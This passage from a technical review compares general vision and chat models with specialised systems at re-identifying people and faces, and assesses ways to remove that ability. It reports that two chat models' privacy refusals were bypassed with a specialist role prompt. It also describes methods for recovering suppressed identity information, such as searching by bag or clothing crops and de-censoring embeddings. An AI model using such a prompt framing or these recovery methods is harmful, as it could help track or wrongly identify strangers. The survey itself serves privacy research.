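Nguyen and colleagues conclude that general representations of objects also carry the features that distinguish people. The loss could explain how this happens. An encoder has to produce similar embeddings for the same van across several frames, despite changes in angle, size and light. The embeddings also have to reflect small differences, such as a dent, a sticker or the shape of a roof rack, to separate that van from other white vans. Re-ID requires both of these abilities. The formula isn't specific to vans, and the encoder computes an embedding for any picture, including one of a pedestrian.

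Much of the difference between pedestrians also lies in the objects they wear or carry, such as a rucksack, a striped shirt or a pair of white shoes. An encoder that has learned to distinguish patterns and shapes on other things can use the same features to tell people apart.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, training with the loss carried over to new individuals of the same category. They trained on 11,318 products from an online shop and tested on 11,316 others, and the top search result was correct for 78.2% of queries. Nguyen and colleagues extended this to a new category.

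This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately from the others. One test would be to vary the number of look-alikes in the training set while keeping its size fixed. If the explanation is right, a model trained on pictures of a thousand white vans should be better at matching people across images than one trained on the same number of pictures of a thousand very different things.

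It also applies less well to ordinary vision-language models than to instance search. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captions, and two women in red coats may have almost the same caption, so training does little to teach the encoder to separate them. *Front-to-Back* (2026), a benchmark for matching vehicles, raises a similar objection to frozen encoders, which are used without further training. They learn to group similar content, so they may represent two white saloon cars in much the same way. The objection covers SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture.

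### Evidence from 2026

The closest thing to a replication comes from research on image generation, where developers want to check whether an edited picture still shows the same subject. *NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) kept SigLIP 2 frozen and trained only a small network on top of it, with about 3.6% of the parameters. The training data had no live subjects. It consisted of 19,000 objects and more than 316,000 look-alikes, each placed on the same background as the original.

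Before this training, SigLIP 2 passed a strict test of preferring the true object to the look-alikes in 30.7% of cases, DINOv2 in 20.4% and CLIP in 10.3%. The shared background often outweighed the difference between the objects. After training, the modified SigLIP 2 passed in 99.2% of cases. The encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained the information needed to separate the objects, much as the gender classifier's output contained information about identity.

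Cvejic and colleagues also compared the model's similarity scores with human judgements of whether generated pictures had preserved their subject. The correlation rose by 0.065 for pictures of humans and by 0.105 for pictures of animals. Training on objects had again improved comparisons of people, this time with a different model and loss. The improvement is modest, though, and agreeing with human raters about generated pictures is a different task from finding a stranger in a gallery of images.

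Frozen encoders can also distinguish very similar objects without extra training. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested them on photographs of near-identical dwarf statues. DINOv2 ranked the right statue first for 93.1% of queries. Accuracy fell to 81.8% when the test excluded other pictures by the query's photographer, so some of the original matches had relied on the circumstances of the photograph, as matches within a video clip can. That is still high for an encoder that was never trained to tell statues apart, which weakens the objection that such models only group similar content. However, the test didn't cover the changes in clothing and movement that occur when tracking people.

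*Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (Al-Zyoud and El Saddik, 2026) tested whether DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, could match parts of faces without face-specific training. Using 200 videos, it found that the encoder matched a region of one person's face to the same region of another's with 83.0% accuracy, against 23.0% for random matching. Matching one person's nose to another's requires the encoder to ignore who they are, so this result is evidence of detailed knowledge of faces but provides little evidence about re-ID.

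Direct tests of frozen encoders on re-ID give this view much less support. On Market-1501, Balasubramanian's scores for SigLIP 2 were 5.7 and 6.0, depending on image resolution, and those for DINOv2 were 1.7 or lower. Nguyen and colleagues reported 14.7 for CLIP as released, but in Balasubramanian's test the version with the same architecture scored 0.43, close to a random ranking. Nguyen and colleagues cut people out of their backgrounds, which probably raised their score, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 34-fold difference. One of the two studies may have processed the images or extracted the embeddings in a way that changed the result. Both papers' code is public, so running the same images through both programs should show which figure is right.

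## Second view: general models are too weak to matter

Anyone who wants to search footage for a person can already get software made for the job. Border agencies, police forces and phone makers use specialised face recognition, as Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel note in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Researchers have also published re-ID models that anyone can download. On this view, a general model that does the same job worse and at a higher cost adds almost nothing to what an investigator or a stalker can already do.

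Balasubramanian's comparison of encoders supports this view for surveillance footage. It includes the specialised models CLIP-ReID (trained on MSMT17) and OSNet (apparently trained on Market-1501), as well as the general-purpose SigLIP 2. The table gives each model's mAP, using the better of two versions of SigLIP 2.

| Test set | CLIP-ReID | OSNet | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 66.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
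| Market-1501 | 50.6 | 83.6 | 6.0 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 58.3 | 19.6 | 9.1 |
| GRID (underground station) | 38.6 | 21.9 | 5.7 |
| LasT (varied everyday scenes) | 16.3 | 2.7 | 14.0 |
| Celeb-reID (press and street photographs) | 7.9 | 3.1 | 15.3 |

On the four surveillance sets, CLIP-ReID scores more than six times as high as SigLIP 2. But a specialised model can fail badly on images from cameras it wasn't trained on. OSNet drops from 83.6 on Market-1501 to 3.4 on MSMT17, below SigLIP 2. On Celeb-reID, SigLIP 2 beats both specialised models. As Balasubramanian suggests, this is probably because its web training data included pictures of the same celebrities. He also counts LasT as a win for SigLIP 2, though CLIP-ReID did better by his own figures.

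### Asking a chat model directly

Those scores come from comparing embeddings. In *Human Re-ID Meets LVLMs*, Hambarde, Samale and Proença (2025) instead showed four chat models pictures from Market-1501 and compared the results with those of PersonViT, a specialised model they had trained on the same dataset.

To keep costs down, they used PersonViT to pick a small sample. They chose 10 queries for which its top result was right and 10 for which it was wrong. For each query they took the 20 gallery pictures that PersonViT ranked highest, 400 in all. The chat models had to label each gallery picture "same" or "different" and give a similarity score between 0 and 1. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first refused on privacy grounds, but all four models answered when given a longer prompt that cast the model as a re-ID specialist and listed features to compare.

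| Model | Accuracy, one picture at a time (%) | Genuine pairs found, one at a time (%) | Accuracy, five at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.3 | 78.8 | 44.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 52.6 | 99.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 44.5 | 85.0 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 91.6 | 46.2 |

ChatGPT-4o found nearly all the genuine pairs because it answered "same" most of the time, and only 44.2% of those answers were right. Its scores imply that about 38% of the pairs were genuine and that it answered "same" for about three-quarters of the impostor pairs. A program that always answered "different" would have been right about 62% of the time, more often than any of the four models.

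The similarity scores were not much use either. Qwen-VL-Max gave nearly the same score to most of the gallery, and the other models also produced many ties, so Hambarde and colleagues couldn't compute a meaningful rank-1 accuracy or mAP. Clothing also misled the models. ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched a person on a motorcycle with a different person who was standing, citing their striped clothes and similar build. Qwen-VL-Max got this pair right, but it cited the change of activity as well as the colours, and a change of activity doesn't show that two images are of different people.

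Hambarde and colleagues conclude that specialised models are consistently better, but their sample makes the gap hard to measure. PersonViT's top result is right for 97.6% of queries in the full Market-1501 test, yet its failures make up half of this sample. Every impostor had also ranked among PersonViT's 20 best matches, so the chat models faced only close look-alikes.

The paper gives no same-or-different accuracy for PersonViT, but it does give the gap between the average genuine score and the average impostor score, divided by the typical spread of the scores. With one picture at a time, this was 0.92 for PersonViT, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.40 for Claude (the paper prints these figures multiplied by 100). So ChatGPT-4o separated people almost as well as the specialised model on these hard cases, and much of its poor accuracy came from too readily judging that two pictures showed the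 same person. With five pictures at a time, ChatGPT-4o's figure fell to 0.19.

### Fifteen models, four pictures

In *MMReID-Bench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 chat models which of four pictures showed the person in the query. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best overall, scoring 92.31% on ordinary photographs, 78.60% when people had changed their clothes and 59.71% on thermal images. The table shows some of the other results, in per cent.

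| Model | Ordinary photographs | Changed clothes | Infrared | Thermal | Written description as query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 71.2 | 48.9 | 38.6 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.3 | 63.0 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Grok-4 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 29.1 | 75.4 |
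| InternVL3-78B | 24.5 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 | 64.6 |

Even the best model got more than a third of the questions on infrared and thermal images wrong, with only four candidates to choose from. Cameras produce these kinds of images at night. Li and colleagues examined 162 of GPT-4.1's errors on thermal images and found that it often focused on small details, such as differences between puffer jackets, and gave too little weight to broader cues such as walking posture.

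Grok-4 and InternVL3-78B scored no better than chance on ordinary photographs, but far above it when the query was a written description. Those questions also required them to examine four pictures, so an inability to make out clothes and build can't fully explain their poor scores on photographs. They may have had trouble keeping track of five pictures at once when the query was also a photograph. Grok-4 also scored 17.50% on partly hidden people, below chance, which suggests that some questions got no valid answer. Li and colleagues list refusals and missing answers among the errors they saw.

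The test did not include a specialised model, so it doesn't show how far chat models trail behind one. *Front-to-Back* compares chat models with SigLIP 2 on vehicles, though SigLIP 2 is a general encoder, not a specialised model. The task was to match a vehicle seen from the front to one of at least three candidates seen from the rear. The best of seven chat models was right 76.6% of the time. SigLIP 2, which only compared embeddings, was right 74.0% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. People shown the same cropped pictures were right 92.2% of the time.

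### Faces

Face verification offers a more direct comparison. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel ran a yes-or-no test on 6,000 image pairs from each of six face datasets. The best open chat model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.10% accuracy and a specialised network averaged 97.31%, so the chat model made about seven times as many errors.

The gap depended heavily on the test pictures. On LFW, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.28% and the specialised network 99.83%. On AgeDB, where the two pictures in each pair are 30 years apart, they scored 66.03% and 98.28%. Another specialised network, trained only on computer-generated faces, still averaged 92.81% over the six sets.

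Larger models did not reliably score higher. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 66.93% accuracy with 3 billion parameters, 76.60% with 7 billion and 70.29% with 32 billion, and all three scored below the older Qwen2-VL-7B. InternVL3 improved by less than half a percentage point between 8 billion and 38 billion parameters. But this accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers "yes", so a larger model could be better at comparing faces and still score lower.

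Some models are also poor at naming people. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that InternVL3.5-14B could reliably name only two of the celebrities it was shown, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. It mistook Lionel Messi for Cristiano Ronaldo in two of four pictures. But this is weak evidence about how well models match images of strangers, because that task does not require names.

### Matching across infrared and thermal cameras

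A night camera may record infrared light or heat, while the reference photograph is usually in ordinary colour. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) tested nine open chat models on such pairs. For each comparison, they used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs and asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both pictures showed the same person.

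The table gives the true match rate at a 1% false match rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest chat model overall, and for two specialised networks, EdgeFace and xEdgeFace. EdgeFace was trained only on colour photographs, while xEdgeFace was trained further to match across different kinds of camera.

| Colour photograph compared with | Qwen3-VL-8B | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared, MCXFace set | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |
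| Near-infrared, CASIA set | 35.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Short-wave infrared, MCXFace set | 13.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Thermal, MCXFace set | 4.0 | 30.3 | 82.0 |
| Thermal, Polathermal set | 25.4 | 33.6 | 97.7 |

EdgeFace is the fairer comparison, since it had no special preparation for infrared either, and it did better every time. Showing Qwen3-VL-8B one genuine and one impostor example beforehand did not reliably help. On the MCXFace set, the model's score fell from 85.7% to 72.0% for near-infrared and from 13.0% to 4.5% for short-wave infrared, but rose from 4.0% to 13.2% for thermal images.

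The two near-infrared results also show how much the choice of threshold matters. On both sets, Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.9%, meaning that at some threshold it wrongly rejected 2.9% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepted 2.9% of impostor pairs. At the stricter threshold that gives a 1% false match rate, it accepted 85.7% of genuine pairs on one set but only 35.1% on the other.

### Errors by ethnicity and gender

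Öztürk and colleagues measured how open chat models' errors on faces vary with ethnicity and gender. They tested nine models with up to 8 billion parameters and excluded one that produced only two different scores. One of the remaining eight, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces.

The researchers tested the models on two datasets. Each comparison in IJB-C is between sets of pictures, with an average of 20 per person, and the researchers averaged a model's scores over every possible pairing. A sample of 10,000 comparisons took about 20 days per model on a high-end graphics processor. Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) has far fewer pictures per comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B, the most accurate of the general models, had an equal error rate of 8.54% on IJB-C and 34.39% on RFW. The table breaks down its rates by ethnic group. The researchers labelled the people in IJB-C themselves, while RFW comes divided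 into groups, with the table's last two named "Asian" and "Indian".

| Dataset | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| RFW | 39.6% | 34.6% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest error rate on Caucasian faces, whereas studies of specialised systems have usually found that darker-skinned people fare worst. On RFW, all eight had their highest error rate on African faces. Testing on one dataset therefore can't establish which group a model will be least accurate for. Gender made less difference. Seven of the eight models had a higher error rate for women on IJB-C, but the gap was never more than 3.8 percentage points.

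These rates were calculated with a separate threshold for each group, which hides part of the problem because a working system would normally apply one threshold to everybody. With a single threshold on RFW, Qwen2-VL-7B's false match rate was about three times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected, and FaceLLM-8B's was nearly five times as high. In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's yes-or-no test, Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 60.40% of African pairs and 76.68% of Caucasian pairs, while their specialised network was right for 98.32% and 99.33%, respectively.

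A model that is too weak to help a competent investigator can still harm people if somebody acts on its answers. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) cites documented cases in which reliance on face recognition alone led to the wrong person being identified as a criminal. A chat model that has a higher error rate and gives a fluent explanation for every match could make such mistakes more likely.

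### Newer models

Most models in these tests are at least a generation old, and some families have improved quickly. On MMReID-Bench, the average over the ten tasks rose from 76.9% for GPT-4o to 84.4% for GPT-4.1, and the score on thermal images rose from 38.6% to 59.7%. Other families did not improve on ordinary photographs. Grok's score fell from 25.9% to 24.8% between its second and fourth versions, and the largest InternVL model's score fell from 29.2% to 24.5%.

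The best result for a general model on faces comes from Estrada-Real and colleagues. They tried 15 open models on a small sample, kept the best four and tested those on 200,000 image pairs from LFW, half of which showed the same person. Google's Gemma 4 31B had an equal error rate of 1.30%, compared with 5.57% for MagFace, the best of three specialised networks.

The specialised networks did unusually badly in this test, so the result may not show that a general model has overtaken them. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's network made errors on 0.17% of LFW pairs. In the newer test, all three networks missed about 6% of genuine pairs, and the figure hardly changed as the threshold became stricter. That suggests a fault in preparing some of the pictures, such as cropping the wrong face. Wrong labels can't account for the misses, because Gemma 4 got most of those pairs right. The specialised networks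 also received tightly cropped faces, while the chat models received the larger original pictures, which showed more hair, clothes and background.

Even against these weak baselines, Gemma 4 lost its lead at strict thresholds. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it missed 6.88% of genuine pairs, compared with 6.05% for AdaFace, another of the specialised networks. At 0.01%, the relevant rate for searching a large gallery, Gemma 4 missed 21.38% and AdaFace missed 6.13%. Estrada-Real and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the chat models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Giving Gemma 4 two other models' scores along with the pictures lowered its equal error rate to 1.08%, but it then missed more genuine pairs at the strictest threshold.

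Gemma 4 is an open model, and nobody seems to have published a re-ID or face test of a commercial model released in 2026. The claim that general models are too weak therefore remains untested for the strongest ones. Privacy is one obstacle to testing them. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues left commercial models out of their infrared and thermal tests to avoid sending biometric data to another company.

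### Re-ranking a specialised model's results

A general model may also be useful for only part of a search. Li and Gong (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, found that a small chat model took 67.8 milliseconds to compare two pictures on one graphics processor. At that speed, comparing one query with all 82,161 pictures in MSMT17's gallery would take over an hour and a half. A specialised model can first narrow the gallery to a shortlist, which the chat model then reorders.

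In Li and Gong's system, the chat model compares the query with each of the specialised model's 40 best matches and answers "Yes" or "No". The software converts the strength of the model's preference for "No" into a distance between 0 and 1, and combines it with the specialised model's own distance:

D = (1 − α) × D_specialised + α × D_chat

With α = 0.2, the chat model's output counts for a fifth of the total. Pictures with a smaller D rank higher. A standard re-ranking method that also uses each picture's nearest neighbours then produces the final order.

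The chat models hardly helped without further training, which supports the view that general models add little. For a specialised model trained on Market-1501 and tested on CUHK03, standard re-ranking alone gave an mAP of 51.8. Adding Qwen2-VL-2B lowered it to 51.3, and adding the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead raised it to 51.9. The score rose to 56.8 only after Li and Gong fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on images of labelled people, which made it a specialised model too.

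*VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) reports a very different result with a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used without further training. The test used CHIRLA, a dataset that follows 22 people through an office with seven cameras over seven months. For each query, two specialised models that had not trained on CHIRLA, SapiensID and DIFFER, ranked the gallery. If both put the same person first, the software kept SapiensID's ranking. For the other 60% of queries, it pooled the top eight pictures from each model and had Qwen3.6-27B rank them.

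The table gives rank-1 accuracy. The middle column shows the result of simply combining the two specialised models' similarity scores.

| CHIRLA test | SapiensID alone | Combined scores | With Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, person reappears | 65.5 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3 | 64.5 | 76.1 |
| Different days | 35.5 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
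| Average | 51.4 | 55.0 | 64.4 |

The chat model raised the average by 13 points over the better specialised model. The gain was about as large across days, when people had changed their clothes, as within a session. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that general models add little to specialised ones.

The chat model behind this gain used more than 99% of the system's computing. In a version with smaller pools, presenting the same candidates in a different order changed the model's first choice in 18% to 31% of the disputed queries. In one failure, it treated long hair as a sign that a person was a woman and ranked the correct pictures lower. The dataset had only 22 people, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a city's cameras.

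Several differences could explain why this test succeeded where Li and Gong's failed. Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than either of their models, it was shown the candidates side by side rather than one at a time, and its ranking replaced the specialised models' ranking instead of being given a fifth of the weight. CHIRLA's images are also sharp enough to show faces. No experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

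In both systems, the specialised models still did the searching. On CHIRLA, the pool contained the right person for 90.8% of the disputed queries. For the other 9.2%, reordering the pool could not have put the right person first.

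## Third view: the ability can be removed

Many developers would rather not ship even a weak ability to match strangers. On this view, they don't have to, because a model can lose most of its ability to match people and still find cars, bags and dogs. Developers can change the training pictures, the embeddings or the search index. Nguyen and colleagues combined the last two approaches and cut their instance-search model's mAP for people from 86.8 to 1.7. Whether that counts as removal depends on how hard someone tries to recover the ability.

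### Blurring faces in the training data

The simplest idea is to hide the faces before training. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but 17% of the pictures contain a face. The researchers trained 15 networks on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces and on pictures with a grey patch over each face. Blurring lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and the grey patch by 0.9. Accuracy fell most for things people hold against their faces, such as masks and harmonicas.

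Yang and colleagues also tested whether these networks could still learn about faces. They trained eight networks further on 5,000 celebrity portraits to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Six of the eight scored higher if their earlier training had used blurred faces. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned only low-level features from ImageNet and learned what they needed about faces from the portraits. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that blurring would prevent a model from learning about faces.

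Hiding faces in the training pictures also has little effect on the general accuracy of vision-language models. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) trained MetaCLIP, an open CLIP-style model, from scratch on its 2.1 billion training examples. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 64.83% when trained on the original pictures, 64.35% with blurred faces and 64.38% with a black square over every face. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing image-text training sets, blurs the faces in its public collection and also found little effect on performance.

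Blurring may not even hide the faces. A Gaussian blur spreads each pixel's value over its neighbours, which leaves much of the information in the picture. An attacker who knows the settings can search for a sharp picture that would produce the same blur. When Mahloujifar and colleagues did this to blurred number plates, the share of characters that text-recognition software read correctly rose from 35% to 88%. Replacing the whole region with its average colour defeated the attack. The researchers used number plates and digits because trying to identify real people from obscured pictures would have raised ethical problems.

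None of these three projects measured whether the trained model was worse at matching people. Xu and colleagues came closer with the AlexNet that they had trained without faces. They trained new final layers for it and for an ordinary AlexNet to tell 133 people apart, using 250 portraits of each. The face-deprived AlexNet was right 69.3% of the time and the ordinary one 65.9%. For ResNet-18, a newer network, the figures were 65.3% without faces and 59.8% with them. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a network with no experience of faces doesn't group them together as one kind of thing, which leaves more room between individuals. However, the new layers learned from labelled pictures of the same 133 people, so the test is weaker evidence about how well the networks match people they weren't trained on.

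Faces may matter little for re-ID. Nguyen and colleagues' models learned to match people from objects alone. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Dietlmeier and others in which anonymising faces gave minimal protection against re-ID. Blurring faces well can protect the people in the training pictures, but it does very little for people whose pictures are given to the model later.

### Pushing people's embeddings apart

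Leaving people out of training hadn't prevented re-ID, so Nguyen and colleagues put them back in and trained the model to confuse them. They added a second term, which they call confusion loss, to the multi-similarity loss:

L = L_MS + λ L_conf

L_conf = (1/γ) log [ 1 + Σ exp(γ(s(i, j) − m)) ]

The sum runs over "forbidden" pairs, which are pictures in the batch that both show people and have a cosine similarity s(i, j) greater than a margin m. The program ignores pairs below the margin because it treats them as far enough apart. γ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs, and λ sets the weight of confusion relative to ordinary training.

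Take two photographs of one woman with a similarity of 0.8, and suppose that m = 0.2 and γ = 10. If this is the only forbidden pair, the loss is

(1/10) log(1 + exp(10 × 0.6)) = 0.60

If training lowers the similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.13. At 0.2, the pair no longer adds to the loss. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which moves the two embeddings apart until a search with one photograph no longer ranks the other near the top.

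The formula never checks whether the two pictures show the same person. A photograph of the woman and one of a man also form a forbidden pair if they are similar enough. To see why the loss still hits re-ID hardest, we can differentiate it with respect to one pair's similarity:

∂L_conf/∂s(i, j) = exp(γ(s(i, j) − m)) / [ 1 + Σ exp(γ(s − m)) ]

This is the strength of the push on that pair. If we add the man's photograph to the example, with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the woman's two photographs, the exponentials are about 403 for the woman's pair and 20 for each of the two mixed pairs. The push is then 403/444 = 0.91 on her pair and 0.045 on each mixed pair, a twentieth as strong. In an encoder that recognises people well, the most similar pairs will mostly show the same person.

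The two terms of the total loss may work against each other. The multi-similarity loss rewards similar embeddings for two pictures of one object. Unless the program leaves people out of that term, the term pulls the woman's photographs together while the confusion loss pushes them apart. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether it does. Such a conflict could explain why they stopped after one pass through the training data, since longer training raised the score for people again. They chose λ, m and the learning rate with an automatic search for values that would lower the score for people and raise it for everything else.

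### Leaving people out of the index

Index exclusion can hide people from searches without changing the model. Instance-search software finds the objects in each frame, computes an embedding for each and stores the embeddings in an index. A search can only return what is in the index, and index exclusion leaves out anything the software has labelled "person".

Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, and Segment Anything, which outlines them. There are four possible outcomes:

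- The detector finds a person and labels them "person". The software leaves them out, as intended.
- The detector misses a person altogether. Nothing about them reaches the index, so a search can't return them either.
- The detector finds a person but labels them as something else, such as a skateboard. Their embedding goes into the index, and a search can return them.
- The detector labels some other object "person". The software leaves it out, and an investigator looking for that object won't find it.

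Only the third outcome exposes anyone. Missing a person completely is harmless here because the same detector determines what enters the index. If the software also stored embeddings of whole frames, a missed person could become searchable.

The third kind of error may not affect everyone equally. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which the accuracy of object and pedestrian detectors differed by skin tone, age and gender. If a detector mislabels one group more often, a larger share of that group will stay searchable. Data are lacking on how large this difference is in grainy or distant surveillance footage.

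### The scores after treatment

The table gives mAP for CLIP. Where there are two numbers, the first is for searches for people and the second is for searches for other objects.

| Test set | Untreated | Confusion loss | Index exclusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 86.8 / 89.9 | 10.6 / 82.8 | 4.4 / 89.0 | 1.7 / 82.0 |
| OVIS | 66.9 / 63.5 | 7.7 / 51.9 | 0.8 / 63.0 | 0.1 / 51.5 |
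| CUHK03, hand-drawn frames | 33.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| CUHK03, detector's frames | 32.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Market-1501 | 23.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the combined result maintains 82% of the performance on other objects, but 82.0 is the score on YouTube-VIS, which is 91% of the untreated model's 89.9. On OVIS, the model kept 81% of its untreated score.

Almost all of the drop in scores for other objects comes from the confusion loss. Index exclusion alone lowered them by less than one point. The case for adding the confusion loss is that it catches people whom the detector mislabels. On Market-1501, for instance, mAP fell to 3.7 with exclusion and to 0.4 with the confusion loss.

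The untreated model also trained for longer, making 15 passes through data without people, while the confusion-loss model made one pass through data with people. Part of the drop on other objects may therefore come from shorter training. Shorter training can't explain the low scores for people, because CLIP scored far higher on every set before any fine-tuning. The treated model has practically no re-ID ability left for an operator who runs the software as supplied and searches with pictures of whole people.

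### Searching with a bag or a shirt

An operator can still try to find someone by searching with part of a picture. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CUHK03 by restricting both the queries and the gallery to a central crop of each person, to bags, or to upper clothing.

| Pictures compared | Untreated mAP | mAP with confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| Central crop | 13.0 | 6.1 |
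| Bag | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Upper clothing | 25.6 | 3.0 |

The treated model kept nearly half of the untreated model's score on central crops, compared with less than 2% on pictures of whole people. (The crop dimensions given in the paper are probably a misprint, because they would leave a strip only 2.5% of the picture's height.) The model was trained with the confusion loss on pictures of people, and a torso or a rucksack presumably doesn't look enough like a person for the encoder to scatter its embeddings.

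An mAP of 6.1 is poor, so an investigator would have to look through many wrong results. But the trick needs no technical skill and no access to the model's parameters. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to work better as software improves at cutting out accessories. They also suggest that religious or cultural garments that were rare in the training data could allow re-identification in the same way.

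They didn't test whether index exclusion stops searches that use partial pictures. I doubt it would stop a search by bag, because the software is meant to find objects like bags. An encoder that can follow a particular rucksack from one camera to the next can also follow whoever is wearing it, and no treatment can prevent this without spoiling the search for rucksacks.

A more basic weakness of exclusion is that the operator has to keep it switched on. The encoder still produces the same embeddings for people, so anyone who controls the software can build a second index that includes people.

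### Identity information that survives censoring

The confusion loss changes the encoder itself, so an operator can't just switch it off. But Nguyen and colleagues tested it only by comparing embeddings directly. They don't report training a new classifier on the treated embeddings or fine-tuning the treated model to match people again. Two photographs of the same woman may have very different embeddings that both still contain enough information to identify her.

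Song and Shmatikov ran tests of this kind on their gender classifier, whose embeddings had revealed which of 500 people was in a picture. They tried two methods of censoring identity during training. Adversarial censoring sets two networks against each other:

minimise over the encoder and gender classifier, and maximise over the discriminator, the average of γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)

Here z is the embedding, y the person's gender and s their identity. The discriminator learns to identify the person from the embedding, which raises the first term. The encoder learns to make the discriminator fail while keeping the gender classifier accurate, and γ sets the weight of the discriminator's failure.

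Information-theoretic censoring has no opponent. It trains the encoder to maximise

I(z, y) − β I(z, x) − λ I(z, s)

where x is the picture and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The embedding should reveal the person's gender, little else about the picture, and as little as possible about who it is. Mutual information is hard to compute, so in practice the program optimises an approximation.

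Song and Shmatikov then attacked the censored embeddings in two ways. In the direct attack, they trained a new classifier to predict identity from the embeddings. In the second attack, which they call de-censoring, they first trained a separate network to recognise identities on labelled pictures. They then trained a small converter to turn each censored embedding into the features that this network produced for the same picture. Finally, they trained a classifier on the converted embeddings.

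| Treatment | Gender accuracy (%) | Identity, direct attack (%) | Identity after de-censoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 33.7 | not tested |
| Adversarial | 97.9 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Information-theoretic | 97.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Guessing | 53.5 | 1.4 | – |

Adversarial censoring hardly worked. An earlier paper had reported better results, but its tests of the embeddings used logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the discriminator used in training. Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker the same design as the discriminator. Information-theoretic censoring cut the direct attack's accuracy by about two-thirds, but the attack still identified people more than seven times as often as guessing.

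Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent on the adversarial result. One lists 30.23% before de-censoring, but the other lists 40.37% after it and a gain of 12.24 points, which implies 28.13% before. Either the 30.23% or the gain is wrong by about two points. The corresponding figures for information-theoretic censoring (10.61% before, 16.40% after and a gain of 5.79 points) are consistent.

With either starting figure, the de-censored embeddings revealed identity more often than the uncensored ones had under the direct attack. The converter's only input was the censored embedding, so that embedding must have contained identity information that the direct attack failed to extract. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that an embedding has lost a person's identity. In their tests, Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings, which is a simpler attack than either of these.

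Censoring worked much better on photographs of places, so near-complete removal is evidently possible for some attributes. The information-theoretic method lowered accuracy at inferring the specific type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from guessing. De-censoring raised it only to 3.1%. The network lost 1.6 points on its real task of telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

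Removal may even be possible for identity, if the censoring is applied early enough in the network. Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial censoring to one layer of the gender network at a time and then retrained the network to recognise identities. When they censored only the last layer, with γ = 0.5, retraining from the third layer still beat a new network by 7.4 points. When they censored the first layer instead, retraining did worse than a new network from four of the five layers and only 0.5 points better from the other, while gender accuracy fell by 1.7 points. At γ = 1, though, censoring the first layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to the level of guessing. The range of settings that blocked retraining with a tolerable loss of accuracy was therefore narrow, and the network was tiny compared with CLIP.

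The confusion loss acts on the final embedding, so after one pass of training, CLIP's earlier layers may well still contain most of what they did before.

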